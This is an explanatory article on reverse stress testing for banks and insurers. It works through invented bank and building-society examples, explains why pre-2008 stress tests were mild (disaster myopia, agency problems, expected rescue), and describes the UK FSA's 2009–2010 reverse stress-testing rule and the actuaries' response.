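# Reverse stress testing and insurers' own risk and solvency assessments

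## What a stress test is, and what changes when it runs backward

A stress test calculates what a given adverse scenario would do to a firm's capital, liquidity or profits. Banks and insurers run stress tests for their own planning and because supervisors require them to. A reverse stress test starts from a bad outcome, often the firm's failure, and searches for the scenarios that would produce it.

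Supervisors took up the reverse test during the financial crisis of 2007–09. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors from the major economies agree common standards, concluded in *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) that the crisis was in many respects far more severe than banks' own stress tests had indicated. It recommended reverse tests as one remedy.

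Firms now use both kinds of test when they assess themselves. Banks do this through the internal capital adequacy assessment process (ICAAP), which covers the capital they need, and insurers through the own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA), which covers their risks and the capital those risks require. In the EU, Article 73 of Directive 2013/36/EU requires banks to carry out an ICAAP, and the European Banking Authority (EBA) lists stress testing among the tools they can use for its forward-looking part.

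### An invented bank and two ways to fail

The following balance sheet belongs to no real bank. The amounts are in billions of euros.

| What the bank owns | | How it pays for it | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 15 | Stable, insured household deposits | 40 |
| Mortgages | 50 | Other household deposits | 30 |
| Business loans | 35 | Companies' operating accounts | 12 |
| | | Long-term bonds | 12 |
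| | | Capital | 6 |
| **Total** | **100** | **Total** | **100** |

Capital is the difference between what the bank owns and what it owes, here 100 minus 94, or 6. The bank has already lent this money out or bought bonds with it, rather than keeping it in a vault. Capital absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. The best grade is Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), which is mostly shares and retained profits. It absorbs losses as soon as they occur, according to *Definition of capital in Basel III* (2019) by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee.

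Supervisors measure capital against assets weighted by risk. In this example, government bonds count for nothing, mortgages for 30% of their value and business loans for all of it, so the invented bank has risk-weighted assets of 0 + 15 + 35 = 50. Its CET1 ratio, which is CET1 capital divided by risk-weighted assets, is 6/50, or 12%. Bankers express changes in the ratio in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a fall from 12% to 9% is 300 basis points. The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets the international minimum at 4.5%. Higher minimums of 6% and 8% apply to wider definitions of capital. The example assumes that some of the bank's long-term bonds count toward those, so that it can follow CET1 alone.

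The bank can fail because its losses exceed its capital. Suppose a deep recession ruins many of its business customers, and the bank writes off 18% of its business loans, or 6.3. It now owns 93.7 and owes 94. In practice its supervisor would step in well before that, since a loss of 3.75 already reduces its capital to 2.25, which is 4.5% of 50.

The bank can also fail without first losing any capital. Suppose every borrower pays on time, but a rumour spreads and households and companies withdraw 20 within a week. The bank pays out the first 15 from its cash and by selling its government bonds. Its only other assets are loans that run for years, so it cannot pay the remaining 5, even though its CET1 ratio is still 12%. If it sells mortgages in a hurry at 80 cents on the euro, it must sell 6.25 of them to raise 5, and the loss of 1.25 reduces its capital, so a run can cause the losses that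 depositors feared.

After the crisis the Basel Committee introduced the liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) against this second danger. The definition is:

LCR = liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

A bank calculates its outflows by multiplying each type of funding by the share expected to leave during the month. In the Basel Committee's *Cash inflows and outflows*, that share is usually 5% for stable household deposits, at least 10% for less stable ones and 25% for the operating accounts that companies need for payments and cash management. For the invented bank, this gives outflows of 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. Ignoring any cash that comes in during the month, its LCR is 15/8, or about 188%. The minimum has been 100% since 2019, although a bank may drop below it in a period of stress (BIS, *Liquidity Coverage Ratio (LCR)*, 2018).

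A ratio of 188% is ordinary. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, found a median of 186% at the starting point of its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). The invented bank still ran out of cash within a week, because depositors withdrew 20 and the calculation allowed for only 8. The LCR is itself a small stress test with one scenario for every bank, so a bank with a good ratio can still run out of cash if depositors withdraw money faster than that scenario assumes.

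Under Solvency II, the EU's insurance regime, an insurer must hold capital at least equal to its Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR), which it calculates with a standard formula or an internal model approved by its supervisor. The calculation differs from a bank's, but forward and reverse stress tests follow the same logic for both.

### The forward test

The 2009 principles describe a stress test as an evaluation of a bank's position under a "severe but plausible" scenario. The test runs from the scenario to its effect on capital. The bank's economists write the scenario, say a recession with rising unemployment and falling house prices. Its risk staff translate that into loss rates, here 0.7% of mortgages and 4% of business loans. The bank loses 0.35 on mortgages and 1.4 on business loans, for a total of 1.75. If it still earns 0.25 before loan losses in the bad year, its capital falls by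 1.5, from 6 to 4.5. If risk-weighted assets stay at 50 (in reality they would move), the CET1 ratio falls by 300 basis points to 9%, still well above the minimum.

A supervisor can give many banks the same scenario and compare them. The Bank of England plans to do this with the largest British banks every other year from 2025, and to use the results in setting their capital buffers.

The bank may also report management actions, which are steps it plans to take under stress, such as selling assets, cutting dividends or raising capital. These can substantially improve or worsen the result. If the invented bank sells 5 of its business loans at full value after the recession, its risk-weighted assets drop to 45 and its ratio rises from 9% to 10%. If buyers pay 10% less than full value, the bank loses 0.5 on the sale and its ratio falls to 4/45, or 8.9%. The price depends partly on how many other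 banks are selling. In its 2026 exercise, the ECB found that 40% of banks counted on selling portfolios or other assets, and it judged some of the planned actions too optimistic for a crisis in which many banks try to do the same at once.

The board learns from a result of 9% that the bank would survive this recession. It learns little about what would make the bank fail, because someone chose the scenario before the loss was known and may have chosen a mild one.

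### The reverse test

The board now starts by fixing the outcome, a fall in the CET1 ratio to the 4.5% minimum. Capital must then shrink from €6 billion to €2.25 billion, a fall of €3.75 billion. Since the bank still earns €0.25 billion, the scenario has to do €4 billion of damage. Any scenario that does so is a breaking scenario. The table gives three, in billions of euros, with loss rates in brackets.

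| Breaking scenario | Mortgage losses | Business loan losses | Extra interest to depositors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business slump | 0.5 (1%) | 3.5 (10%) | 0 | 4.0 |
| Housing crash | 3.0 (6%) | 1.0 (2.9%) | 0 | 4.0 |
| Price war for deposits | 0 | 1.9 (5.4%) | 2.1 | 4.0 |

In the price war, rivals offer savers better rates. The bank has to pay 3 percentage points more on its 70 of household deposits to keep them, while the income from its old mortgages doesn't change.

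There are many more. Write *m* for the loss rate on mortgages and *b* for the loss rate on business loans. Even if the bank faces no other risk, every pair that satisfies

50*m* + 35*b* = 4

is an answer, from no mortgage losses and an 11.4% loss on business loans to an 8% loss on mortgages and none on business loans. That is a whole line of scenarios from two risks, and a real bank faces dozens. This is the main difference between the two directions. A forward test, once the bank has settled its model, turns one scenario into one loss. Working backward, the bank gets from one loss to an unlimited set of scenarios, and the arithmetic gives it no reason to prefer any of them.

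The choice of outcome also matters. The Basel Committee's current text, *Stress testing* (2026), gives a breach of regulatory ratios, insolvency and illiquidity as examples. If the board of the invented bank had chosen illiquidity, the breaking scenarios would have been runs of more than 15, which might not include any of the rows in the table. The UK rule uses business plan failure, the point at which the market loses confidence in a firm and it can no longer carry on its business. This may happen before the firm breaches any ratio. The outcome can also be less severe than failure. In 2026 the ECB set banks a fall in the CET1 ratio of at least 300 basis points, which would leave the invented bank at 9% and still in business. The method can also be applied to a whole banking system. During the Covid pandemic, the Bank of England ran a desk-based reverse test to find what economic conditions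 would drain a given amount of capital from British banks.

### Which answer to choose

Since a board cannot discuss an endless list, somebody has to pick, and there are at least three defensible ways of doing it.

One way to choose among the breaking scenarios is by plausibility. If the invented bank's records contain a few years in which business loans lost 10% and none in which mortgages lost 6%, the bank would choose the business slump. To do this properly, it needs a probability model of the shocks, which it can use to search mathematically for the most plausible breaking scenario. But the model has to be right about rare events, on which there is the least data. The Basel Committee concluded from the crisis that estimating the probability of stress events in advance is problematic, because the statistical relationships behind such estimates tend to break down under stress.

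Another rule is relevance to the firm. The ECB asked each bank for the scenario most relevant and material to itself, and said this need not be the most likely one. If most of the invented bank's mortgages are in a single port city with one large employer, its board should probably look at the housing crash, even if such crashes have been rare elsewhere. This rule draws on things the firm knows about itself that national statistics would not show. It also leaves the choice to the people whose business plan is being examined, and they may find some scenarios more comfortable than others.

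The third is what the firm can do about it. The price war may not be the most likely threat or the one closest to the bank's main business, but the board could prepare for it now, for instance by relying more on long-term bonds or making fewer fixed-rate mortgages. The Basel Committee had this use in mind in its example of a bank with large holdings of complex credit products. Before the crisis, such a bank could have asked what would cause widespread losses on them, then checked whether its hedges would still work once trading had dried up and the firms on the other side of the contracts had weakened. The risk is that the board stops discussing a scenario because it has no remedy, when that scenario might be the best argument for leaving a line of business.

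On these assumptions, each rule selects a different row of the table. A firm that reports only one scenario that would break it must therefore have chosen that scenario by some rule, even if it did not write the rule down. A reader who does not know the rule cannot tell whether the scenario is the most likely danger or only the most convenient to discuss.

### The supervisors

A handful of public bodies wrote the rules for these exercises or act on the results.

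| Body | Dates | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee on Banking Supervision | Since 1974 | Agrees international standards for banks, which its members put into their own law; supervises no bank itself |
| Financial Services Authority (FSA) | Full powers 2001–2013 | Single UK supervisor of banks, insurers and markets |
| Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) | Since 2013 | Successor to the FSA for the safety and soundness of UK banks and insurers; part of the Bank of England |
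| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Since 2013 | Successor to the FSA for the conduct of firms and markets, and for the soundness of many smaller firms |
| European Banking Authority (EBA) | Since 2011 | Writes guidelines and drafts technical rules for banks across the EU |
| European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) | Since 2011 | Does the same for insurers and pension funds |
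| European Central Bank (ECB) | Bank supervisor since 2014 | Directly supervises the largest banks of the euro area |

A supervisor that finds a bank's own assessment inadequate can press the bank to hold more capital, take less risk or manage its risks better. These are the three responses that the Basel Committee lists in its current text.

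## Why firms ran mild stress tests before 2008

Before the crisis, banks tended to use mild scenarios in their stress tests. In the media release for its *Principles for sound stress testing* (2009), the Basel Committee said one weakness was that banks had underestimated how severe a stress could be and how long it could last. Basel II, the international capital standard at the time, already required banks to stress test their loan portfolios. But the committee concluded that these tests would not have produced large losses compared with banks' capital buffers or their actual losses, according to a passage quoted in Risk.net's *Basel releases stress-testing guidance*.

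There are three main explanations for the mild tests. Bankers may have misjudged the probability of a disaster. They may have had personal reasons not to show anyone a severe result. Or the owners and lenders of banks may have expected the state to pay for a disaster, and so seen too little benefit in studying one. All three could be true, but they call for different remedies, and a reverse stress test does not address all of them.

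### Disaster myopia

Disaster myopia is the tendency to underestimate the probability of rare disasters as time passes since the last one. Guttentag and Herring (1986) used the idea in *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* to explain the debt crisis that began in August 1982, when several large borrowing countries could not service their debts. That December, loans to Brazil averaged 48.8% of capital at nine of the biggest American banks, and loans to Mexico another 45.2%. A total loss on both would have used up nearly all of the banks' capital.

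Guttentag and Herring took their explanation from psychology. Under the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described, people judge how probable an event is by how easily they can recall or imagine an example. This works well enough for common events, but the estimate for a rare disaster falls with every year that passes since the last one. Under the threshold heuristic, which goes back to Herbert Simon's work on how people ration their attention, people treat a low enough probability as zero. Some such rule is unavoidable, because a board that tried to discuss every conceivable disaster would never decide anything. When the two combine, a bank's estimate of the danger falls through the quiet years until it is below the threshold, and the bank stops planning for the disaster.

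Herring's *Countercyclical Provisions, a Partial Answer to Disaster Myopia*, based on a 2017 talk in Madrid, describes how disaster myopia reverses once a disaster happens. Everyone can then imagine another one, and their estimate of its probability jumps above the true probability. Lenders then pull back too far, which makes the crisis worse.

Competition weeds out careless lenders in consumer lending, where bad loans are frequent and a bank that misjudges its risks soon loses money. But a bank that ignores a once-in-a-generation shock may do well for decades, and meanwhile it can undercut a prudent rival that charges borrowers for the danger. Guttentag and Herring gave the example of foreign bonds sold in the United States in the 1920s. Of about 800 issues, only two interrupted their payments to investors before the 1930s were under way, and those two kept paying until 1929 and 1932. By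 1937, 84% of the bonds issued between 1920 and 1930 were in some degree of default.

### What ten calm years can prove

Suppose that a crisis has a 4% chance of happening each year, independently of the year before, or once in 25 years on average. The probability of ten years without one is

0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

or about 66%. Ten calm years are therefore what one should expect to see in a world where crises are a serious danger, and they are weak evidence of safety. It would take 74 calm years in a row before the chance of such a run fell below 5%.

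A model that estimates the yearly probability of a crisis by counting crises in those ten years gives an estimate of zero. A more careful analyst would start from what she believed before. Suppose she thought the true figure was equally likely to be 4% or 1%, which makes her average estimate 2.5%. Ten years without a crisis have a probability of 66% if the true figure is 4%, and 90% if it is 1%. By Bayes' rule, which weights each possibility by how well it predicted the data, her confidence in the lower figure rises from 50% to 58%, and her average estimate falls only from 2.5% to about 2.3%.

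Guttentag and Herring pointed out that even if a plain floods only once in 25 years, several centuries of records give a good estimate of the danger as long as the land and climate stay the same. Economies change between crises, so a bank must choose between recent data that contain no disaster and old data that may no longer apply. Herring (1999) warned in *Credit Risk and Financial Instability* that the new models of credit risk performed well for frequent losses but were poorly suited to rare, severe ones.

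### Haldane's speech

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, measured how much the choice of years had mattered. In his February 2009 London speech, *Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane, 2009), he compared the years 1998 to 2007, which he called the Golden Decade, with British records, some of which went back to the 17th century.

The UK supervisor, the FSA, asked banks to simulate the kind of stress that occurs once in 25 years. A bank that looked at the 25 years before 2007 would have found a worst annual fall in GDP of 1.4%. Over the full record, which starts in 1857, the average 1-in-25-year stress was a fall of 3.8%. The difference is partly bad luck, because a 25-year window has a 36% chance (0.96²⁵) of containing no 1-in-25-year event.

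Using a shorter window of data is much worse. During the Golden Decade, growth averaged 2.9% a year with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of only 0.6 points. A fall of 3.8% is 11 standard deviations below that average, and a model built on a bell curve would put its probability at effectively zero. Over the long record, growth averaged 2.0% with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so the same fall is only about two standard deviations below average. Haldane quoted the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, who told a newspaper in August 2007 that his bank was seeing 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row, and said the simpler explanation was that the model was wrong.

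He also calculated how the error affected the price of put options, whose sellers must compensate buyers if share prices drop below an agreed level. He compared what a seller would have charged in mid-2007 on the evidence of the Golden Decade with a fair price based on the long record. An option covering any fall from the current level was about 45% below the fair price, and one that paid out only if shares lost half their value was nearly 90% below it. The underpricing was thus greatest for the disasters that a stress test is supposed to examine. Haldane also considered a five-year option sold in June 2007 to cover falls of more than 40%. By the time he spoke, hedging it would have cost the seller roughly 60 times the original premium.

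Haldane called these figures illustrative, and they assume that the long record shows the true risk. That record includes two world wars and years when Britain had no modern central bank or welfare state. A banker in 2006 had some grounds for thinking that deep slumps had become rarer, but was wrong to be nearly certain of it after such a short time.

### The banker at the seminar

Some years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the FSA held seminars with banks about their stress tests. Haldane recalled that at the first meeting, officials asked which stresses the banks routinely used and found that they were very modest. The officials wondered whether the reason was disaster myopia or the difficulty of tracing how trouble spreads from one bank to another.

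One of the bankers gave a simpler answer, which Haldane said left the others looking at their shoes. The banker said that no individual or team had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management. If a severe shock came, they would very likely lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the authorities would have to step in to save the bank and others like it.

The part of this answer about bonuses and jobs describes what economists call an agency problem, in which people who act for somebody else have interests of their own. An employee who produces a frightening result may lose his colleagues profitable business now to prevent a loss that would probably fall on somebody else. If the chance of a crisis is 4% each year, a manager who moves on after three years has an 88% chance of leaving before one happens. Rarer shocks and more frequent job changes widen the gap between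 the employee's interest and the bank's. Guttentag and Herring described the same conflict in the 1980s. Loan officers' pay and influence depended on current revenue, while the staff who limited risk had no visible results in a good year.

Haldane also described what happened around the time of the crisis when the authorities asked banks to run a common economic scenario through their models. Some replied that a new test would take months, because they did the exercise only once a year for the supervisor. That is too slow to help a bank manage its risks. He concluded that banks had used stress testing to manage their regulators rather than their risks, and called it "regulatory camouflage".

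The seminar story is one official's memory of what one unnamed banker said, and the silence of the others in the room does not show how many of them agreed. But the banker was speaking against his own industry's interest in front of its supervisors, which makes the story more credible than a typical anecdote.

### Who pays for the disaster

The banker's remark about the authorities points to a different problem, one that would remain even if every employee worked faithfully for the shareholders. Take a bank with equity of €5 billion and a line of business that earns €0.5 billion in a calm year and loses €20 billion in a crisis. Shareholders have limited liability, which means that they can lose what they have invested but nothing more. The owners bear 5 of the loss and somebody else bears 15. If the yearly chance of a crisis is 4%, the expected results in billions of euros a year are:

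For everyone together: 0.96 × 0.5 − 0.04 × 20 = −0.32

For the owners: 0.96 × 0.5 − 0.04 × 5 = +0.28

The owners are right to want the business even though it loses money on average. They estimate the probability exactly right, so disaster myopia does not explain their choice.

Limited liability alone does not produce this result, because the bank's lenders should charge for the risk. Their expected loss is 0.04 × 15, or €0.6 billion a year. If they charged that much more in interest, the owners would lose €0.32 billion instead of gaining €0.28 billion, and would give up the business. But lenders don't charge for the risk if they can't see it, or if they expect the state to repay them. In 1984, nine days after a run began on the Chicago bank Continental Illinois, the US authorities guaranteed all its depositors and other general creditors, though its shareholders and managers lost heavily.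 Guttentag and Herring observed that governments usually protect a big bank's creditors, and that the bank can borrow more cheaply because lenders expect this.

A state is more likely to help on generous terms when many banks are in trouble than when one bank is in trouble because of its own mistake. Banks therefore have a reason to keep their exposures similar to those of their peers, and the least reason to study scenarios in which they would all fail together.

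### The evidence for each explanation

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) distinguish ignorance from bad incentives by tracing the homes that mid-level managers in securitisation, the business of packaging loans into tradable securities, bought and sold for themselves. If these managers had known in 2004–06 that a crash was coming and kept selling mortgage securities for the bonus, they should have been careful with their own money, because no employer or government would cover their losses on a private house. But the average manager neither timed the market nor showed caution, and certain groups aggressively increased their housing exposure. In a summary quoted in Kling's *Knowledge vs. Incentives*, the researchers add that the managers bought second homes and traded up to more expensive ones, and did so more in Southern California, where the bubble was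 bigger, than around New York.

This is good evidence that many people close to the mortgage business did not see the crash coming. It is weaker evidence about stress tests, because mid-level managers in securitisation did not necessarily choose the scenarios or set the limits. It also does not show that availability caused their error. Cheng, Raina and Xiong mention wishful thinking and groupthink as possible mechanisms in a column on the same research, *Distorted beliefs and financial sector*. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer offer another in *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles*, in which people give too much weight to outcomes that the latest news has made more likely. Good news then leads them to neglect risk, regardless of how long ago the last disaster was.

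Cornand and Gimet (2012), in *The 2007–2008 financial crisis*, tested the disaster myopia hypothesis on the banking sector and reported that the myopia was present before the crisis. Any such test is limited because, as Guttentag and Herring acknowledged at the outset, nobody knows the true probability of a rare economic shock, even after it has happened. Nobody can therefore prove that a bank's estimate was too low. A bank that takes on more risk during a long calm may have forgotten the danger, or it may remember the danger and expect the state to cover its losses.

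The supervisors' behaviour supports the misperception explanation. They had no trading bonuses to protect and would have to deal with any rescue, yet Haldane admitted that the stress tests the authorities themselves required had relied too heavily on the Golden Decade.

Other facts fit more than one explanation. The Basel Committee found that banks had often ignored the results of their stress tests, according to Risk.net's *BoE stability chief calls for stress war games*. A manager might ignore a bad result because he thinks the scenario can't happen, or because acting on the result would cut his bonus. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, reported that Herring and Susan Wachter found signs of disaster myopia in property lending, together with moral hazard (taking risks because others will bear the loss) and poor information.

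The causes can also reinforce each other. Guttentag and Herring argued that pay tied to short-term results and the hope of a rescue discourage banks from spending money on information about rare shocks. A banker with no reason to look for trouble may sincerely believe there is none and buy a second home. The purchase would look like evidence against the incentive explanation, even though incentives had helped keep him ignorant. Misperception was very probably a real cause of the mild tests, but the evidence does not show how large a cause it was, or how much of it would have remained under better-designed pay and without the prospect of a rescue.

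### Which of these a reverse test could cure

Each explanation leads to its own remedies, and the same writers who proposed or discussed them also saw their weak points.

| Cause of mild tests | Possible remedies | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Scenarios written by the authorities; reserves that a fixed rule requires in good years | Supervisors can share the general optimism (Guttentag and Herring) |
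| Agency problems in the firm | Pay that the bank defers and can claw back; test results that go to the risk committee | The effect of the pay rules is uncertain (Herring) |
| Expected rescue | More capital; published results, so that investors can price the risk | Banks may respond to higher capital by taking larger risks (Guttentag and Herring) |

A compulsory reverse test helps most against misperception. Under the threshold heuristic, a bank leaves scenarios it regards as practically impossible out of a forward test. A reverse test requires the bank to describe its own failure even if it thinks failure is that unlikely. Guttentag and Herring saw a similar merit in how American supervisors dealt with foreign lending in the 1980s. The supervisors made banks measure their exposure to each country and made sure that directors saw the large exposures. This helped where the trouble was inattention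 or poor communication, but the supervisors adopted it only after exposures had become very high.

Disaster myopia can return, however, when the bank judges which failure scenarios are plausible. The directors of the invented bank might accept that a 10% loss on business loans would make it fail, then dismiss the possibility because nothing like it had happened in ten years. A reverse test makes them consider the disaster but gives them no better estimate of its probability.

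Making the reverse stress test compulsory helps with agency problems. Employees make themselves unpopular by volunteering a severe scenario, but not by doing their jobs when a rule requires one. Directors can also no longer claim that nobody warned them. But the test doesn't change anyone's pay, and staff who don't want to alarm the board can still choose a failure scenario so far-fetched that nobody feels obliged to act on it.

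A reverse stress test cannot remove the expectation of rescue. The owners in the example above already know what a crisis would cost, and they gain from the business because most of that cost falls on others. They would change their minds if they had more of their own money at stake. With the same figures, their expected gain disappears once equity reaches €12 billion, because their expected loss in a crisis (0.04 × €12 billion) then equals the €0.48 billion they expect to earn from calm years. A reverse test could help a supervisor see that the bank needs more capital, but the supervisor would still have to demand it.

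Banks also face a danger that they cannot find by looking only at themselves. Haldane noted that a bank needs to know about its trading partners' partners, and that tracing the full effects of Lehman Brothers' failure would have required a map of the entire financial network. He wanted the authorities to set common scenarios, feed the banks' reactions back into the next round of the test, and publish the results for each bank. His five-point plan contained one sentence on reverse tests, which the FSA had proposed two months earlier.

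## The UK rule that firms must test their business plans to failure, from 2008

In December 2008 the FSA proposed requiring British banks and insurers to run reverse stress tests. The rule took effect two years later, and most of its wording remains in the UK's current rules for banks. The rule requires a firm to describe how it could fail, judge how likely that is, and act if the danger is too great.

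### Northern Rock and the consultation

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender under the FSA's supervision, had relied heavily on borrowing in financial markets. Those markets seized up in August 2007, and a month later savers queued outside the lender's branches to withdraw their deposits. In consultation paper CP08/24, the FSA said that British firms' stress tests were still too weak to prevent a similar crisis, according to Risk.net's *FSA plans reverse stress tests*.

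The FSA found that firms often assumed a disruption would be short, even though markets had already been in trouble for more than a year. Firms considered how risks might combine within their trading books (the securities they hold to buy and sell), but not across the rest of the business. Northern Rock's weakness had been in its business model, but most firms had not seriously challenged their own. The FSA had made similar complaints in an open letter to chief executives. Risk.net's *Banks should improve stress testing, says UK FSA* quotes the FSA as "struck by how mild" some of the scenarios were, and few firms had looked for a scenario that might force them to cut their dividend.

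The FSA also suspected moral hazard. It said managers felt able to handle moderate trouble themselves and expected the authorities to step in during a severe, market-wide crisis. The unnamed banker in Haldane's story said nearly the same thing. But the two accounts may not be independent, because the FSA had helped run the seminars where the banker spoke.

According to Finance Train's *FSA Proposed Changes to Reverse Stress Testing*, the FSA wanted firms to explore the weak points of their business plans, including remote ones, and to prepare better for emergencies. It did not aim to prevent every failure, but it wanted a firm to survive a shock long enough for the market to regain confidence in it, or for the firm to shrink and restructure. Failing that, the firm should last until a buyer takes it over or the authorities close it in an orderly way.

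### The two duties and the meaning of failure

The FSA published its final policy, PS09/20, in December 2009. Firms had 12 months to add reverse tests to their existing stress tests, as Langton reported in *FSA introduces reverse stress testing requirement* (2009). The rule became chapter 20 of the FSA's Senior Management Arrangements, Systems and Controls sourcebook (SYSC 20). It applied to banks, building societies and most insurers from 14 December 2010, and to larger investment firms from 28 March 2011. A firm in a group had to test both itself and the group as a whole.

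The text, which the PRA keeps online as *Reverse stress testing*, requires a firm to identify a range of adverse circumstances that would make its business plan unviable and assess how likely they are. If the risk of failure is unacceptably high compared with the firm's risk appetite (the amount of risk it has decided to accept), the firm must also take measures to prevent or reduce that risk. Its board or senior managers must approve the test at least once a year.

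A firm's business plan fails when a loss of market confidence stops the firm from carrying on its business. In the examples given in the FSA's guidance, most of the firm's counterparties (the other parties to its contracts) refuse to deal with it, or its shareholders refuse to provide new capital. This can happen well before the firm's financial resources run out, as it did to the invented bank that suffered a run.

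This definition is closer to how banks fail than a breach of a capital ratio is, but it is harder to apply because a bank can only estimate how large a loss would make its lenders lose confidence, whereas it can calculate the loss that would reduce its CET1 ratio to 4.5%. The FSA could ask for that estimate, expressed as the level of financial resources at which the firm believed it would fail.

### A building society works through the steps

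The FSA held two rounds of meetings with firms in 2010 to answer their questions, and published the answers in April 2011 as *Reverse stress-testing surgeries*. Together, the answers describe a procedure that starts with a first list of scenarios and ends with the changes a firm should make.

This example applies the procedure to an invented building society, a lender owned by its savers and borrowers. Amounts are in millions of pounds.

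| What the society owns | | How it pays for it | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and government bonds | 350 | Members' savings | 1,500 |
| Home loans | 1,350 | Borrowing from banks and companies | 350 |
| Loans on commercial property | 300 | Capital | 150 |
| **Total** | **2,000** | **Total** | **2,000** |

The board first decides what would count as failure, which the FSA left to each firm. It may start from a cause, such as lenders noticing that the society has too many loans on commercial property, from a consequence, such as lenders refusing to renew their loans, or from the impact on the business, such as a complete halt to new lending. This board starts from the lenders' refusal, and judges that they would stop renewing once losses reached £50 million, leaving the society with £100 million of capital. If the regulatory minimum is £70 million, the society would fail with £30 million more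 capital than the rules require. The board adds that the society would also fail if withdrawals exceeded the cash it could raise.

Next, the society lists a wide range of scenarios over three to five years. The FSA wanted firms to include both slow scenarios and sudden ones, such as the discovery of a large internal fraud. A firm could also include a scenario in which it took too little risk and lost its business to competitors. At the first round of meetings, the FSA had illustrated the range of scenarios with a cube. When asked whether firms had to submit eight tests to cover the cube's extremes, the FSA replied that each firm should decide whether the extremes were relevant to it.

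The society then works out how much its existing management actions would help. It could save £15 million by cutting costs in a slump, or £20 million over five years by closing branches. It could also borrow £100 million against its home loans.

| Scenario | Before management actions | After existing actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slump in commercial property | Loss of 60 | Loss of 45 | Survives |
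| The same slump with a fall in house prices | Loss of 87 | Loss of 72 | Fails |
| Large fraud by lending staff | Short of cash by 200 | Short of cash by 100 | Fails |
| Collapse of the company that runs its accounts | Short of cash by 150 | Short of cash by 50 | Fails |
| Cheaper online rivals for five years | Loss of 75 | Loss of 55 | Fails |
| Nuclear war | Not calculated | Not calculated | Implausible |

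The society loses 20% of its commercial loans to the slump and 2% of its home loans to the fall in house prices. The fraud costs only £20 million, but savers and lenders withdraw £550 million when they hear about it.

The society now drops nuclear war, because the FSA wanted plausible events. It also drops the commercial property slump, because the scenarios in the final test must make the firm fail even after it has taken every action available to it. The society might still report the slump, since it survives by only £5 million and the FSA was interested in scenarios that exposed serious problems without causing failure. The society has to document how it chose the final scenarios, but not which ones it dismissed as too unlikely, so a supervisor might never learn about a danger that the board had wrongly dismissed.

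Four breaking scenarios remain, and the board ranks them by likelihood. The FSA did not require a probability for each one, so a small firm does not have to invent a figure for something that has never happened to it. Ranking also reduces the effect of disaster myopia, because the board assumes that the society fails when it compares the scenarios. One of them must therefore come first, however remote failure seems.

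However, ranking the scenarios does not show whether even the most likely one is likely enough to act on. The rule requires action only when the risk exceeds the firm's appetite, and to judge that, the board needs some idea of how likely each scenario is. A board could rank online rivals first, conclude that all four scenarios are remote, and take no action.

If the board finds the risk too high, it must consider what to do before any of the scenarios happens. The society could strengthen an existing management action by preparing more of its home loans as security, so that it could borrow £250 million in a crisis instead of £100 million. That would give it enough cash to survive the fraud or the collapse of its supplier. It could also change its business plan by moving half of its commercial lending into home loans. It would then lose £30 million on commercial loans and £30 million on home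 loans in the combined slump. Cost cuts would reduce the total loss to £45 million, which the society would survive. Neither measure protects it from cheaper rivals, so it might also start looking for another society to merge with.

Senior managers could sign off the test, but the FSA recommended that the board do so. It also expected directors to suggest possible causes of failure, challenge the results and approve changes to the method. Small firms could do most of the analysis in words, but the FSA expected large and complex firms to include more calculations from the start.

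### Why the FSA did not charge capital for the result

The FSA said it would not use the tests directly to set capital requirements. A supervisor who did so might tell the building society to raise another £22 million, because it fails once it loses £50 million and the combined slump costs it £72 million. The FSA wanted to learn what firms themselves thought were the weaknesses of their business models, and to improve how they managed risk.

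More capital would often be the wrong remedy. An extra £22 million would not cover the society's £100 million cash shortfall after the fraud. A capital charge would also have no natural limit, because a reverse test always ends with a scenario that breaks the firm. If the society raised the money, the next year's test would have to find a loss large enough to break it again, and the supervisor could demand still more capital.

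A firm that had to hold capital against every weakness it reported would have a strong reason to report only far-fetched ones. Without a direct capital charge, a firm loses less by being candid, but it also has less reason to work hard on the test. A dull scenario brings no direct penalty, and the FSA told firms that it would respond to a poor test with feedback and a chance to try again. Several of the firms it surveyed for the policy statement had expected no additional IT costs, which may mean that the rule fitted well with their existing tests or that they did not plan to do much more.

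The FSA kept some indirect pressure on both. It could still raise a firm's capital requirement if a reverse test exposed general shortcomings in the firm's governance. New risks could also affect the firm's Pillar 2 assessment, which covers capital for risks outside the standard minimum. And the FSA could require specific measures if a firm had not done enough and its failure would threaten consumers or the market. These powers gave firms a reason to take the test seriously, but a manager could reasonably fear that a frank answer would raise the firm's capital requirement.

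The FSA said it might also compare the tests across firms to look for a common cause of failure, such as the collapse of a company that provides a service to many of them. If twenty building societies named the same supplier, the FSA would learn that the supplier's collapse could threaten all of them, which no single society could learn from its own test.

### The actuaries' objection

The Actuarial Profession represented Britain's actuaries, who assess the finances of insurers and pension funds. In its response of 23 March, *FSA Consultation Paper 08/24* (2009), it argued that the FSA had not made a case for applying the test to insurers. It also found the name "reverse stress test" misleading and preferred "business model stress test".

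Its main argument concerned run-off, in which an insurer stops selling policies and pays the claims on those it has already sold. When life insurers calculated their capital, they already had to consider the cost of closing and running off their business, and to hold that amount if it exceeded what they needed as a going concern. General insurers, which cover risks such as fire and motor accidents, had to do so under Pillar 2. Many insurers were already in run-off, and they had not generally had difficulty making arrangements with counterparties such as reinsurers, the firms that insure insurers. The Profession asked the FSA to exempt all insurers or, failing that, either to exempt those substantially in run-off or to give guidance on what the test meant for them.

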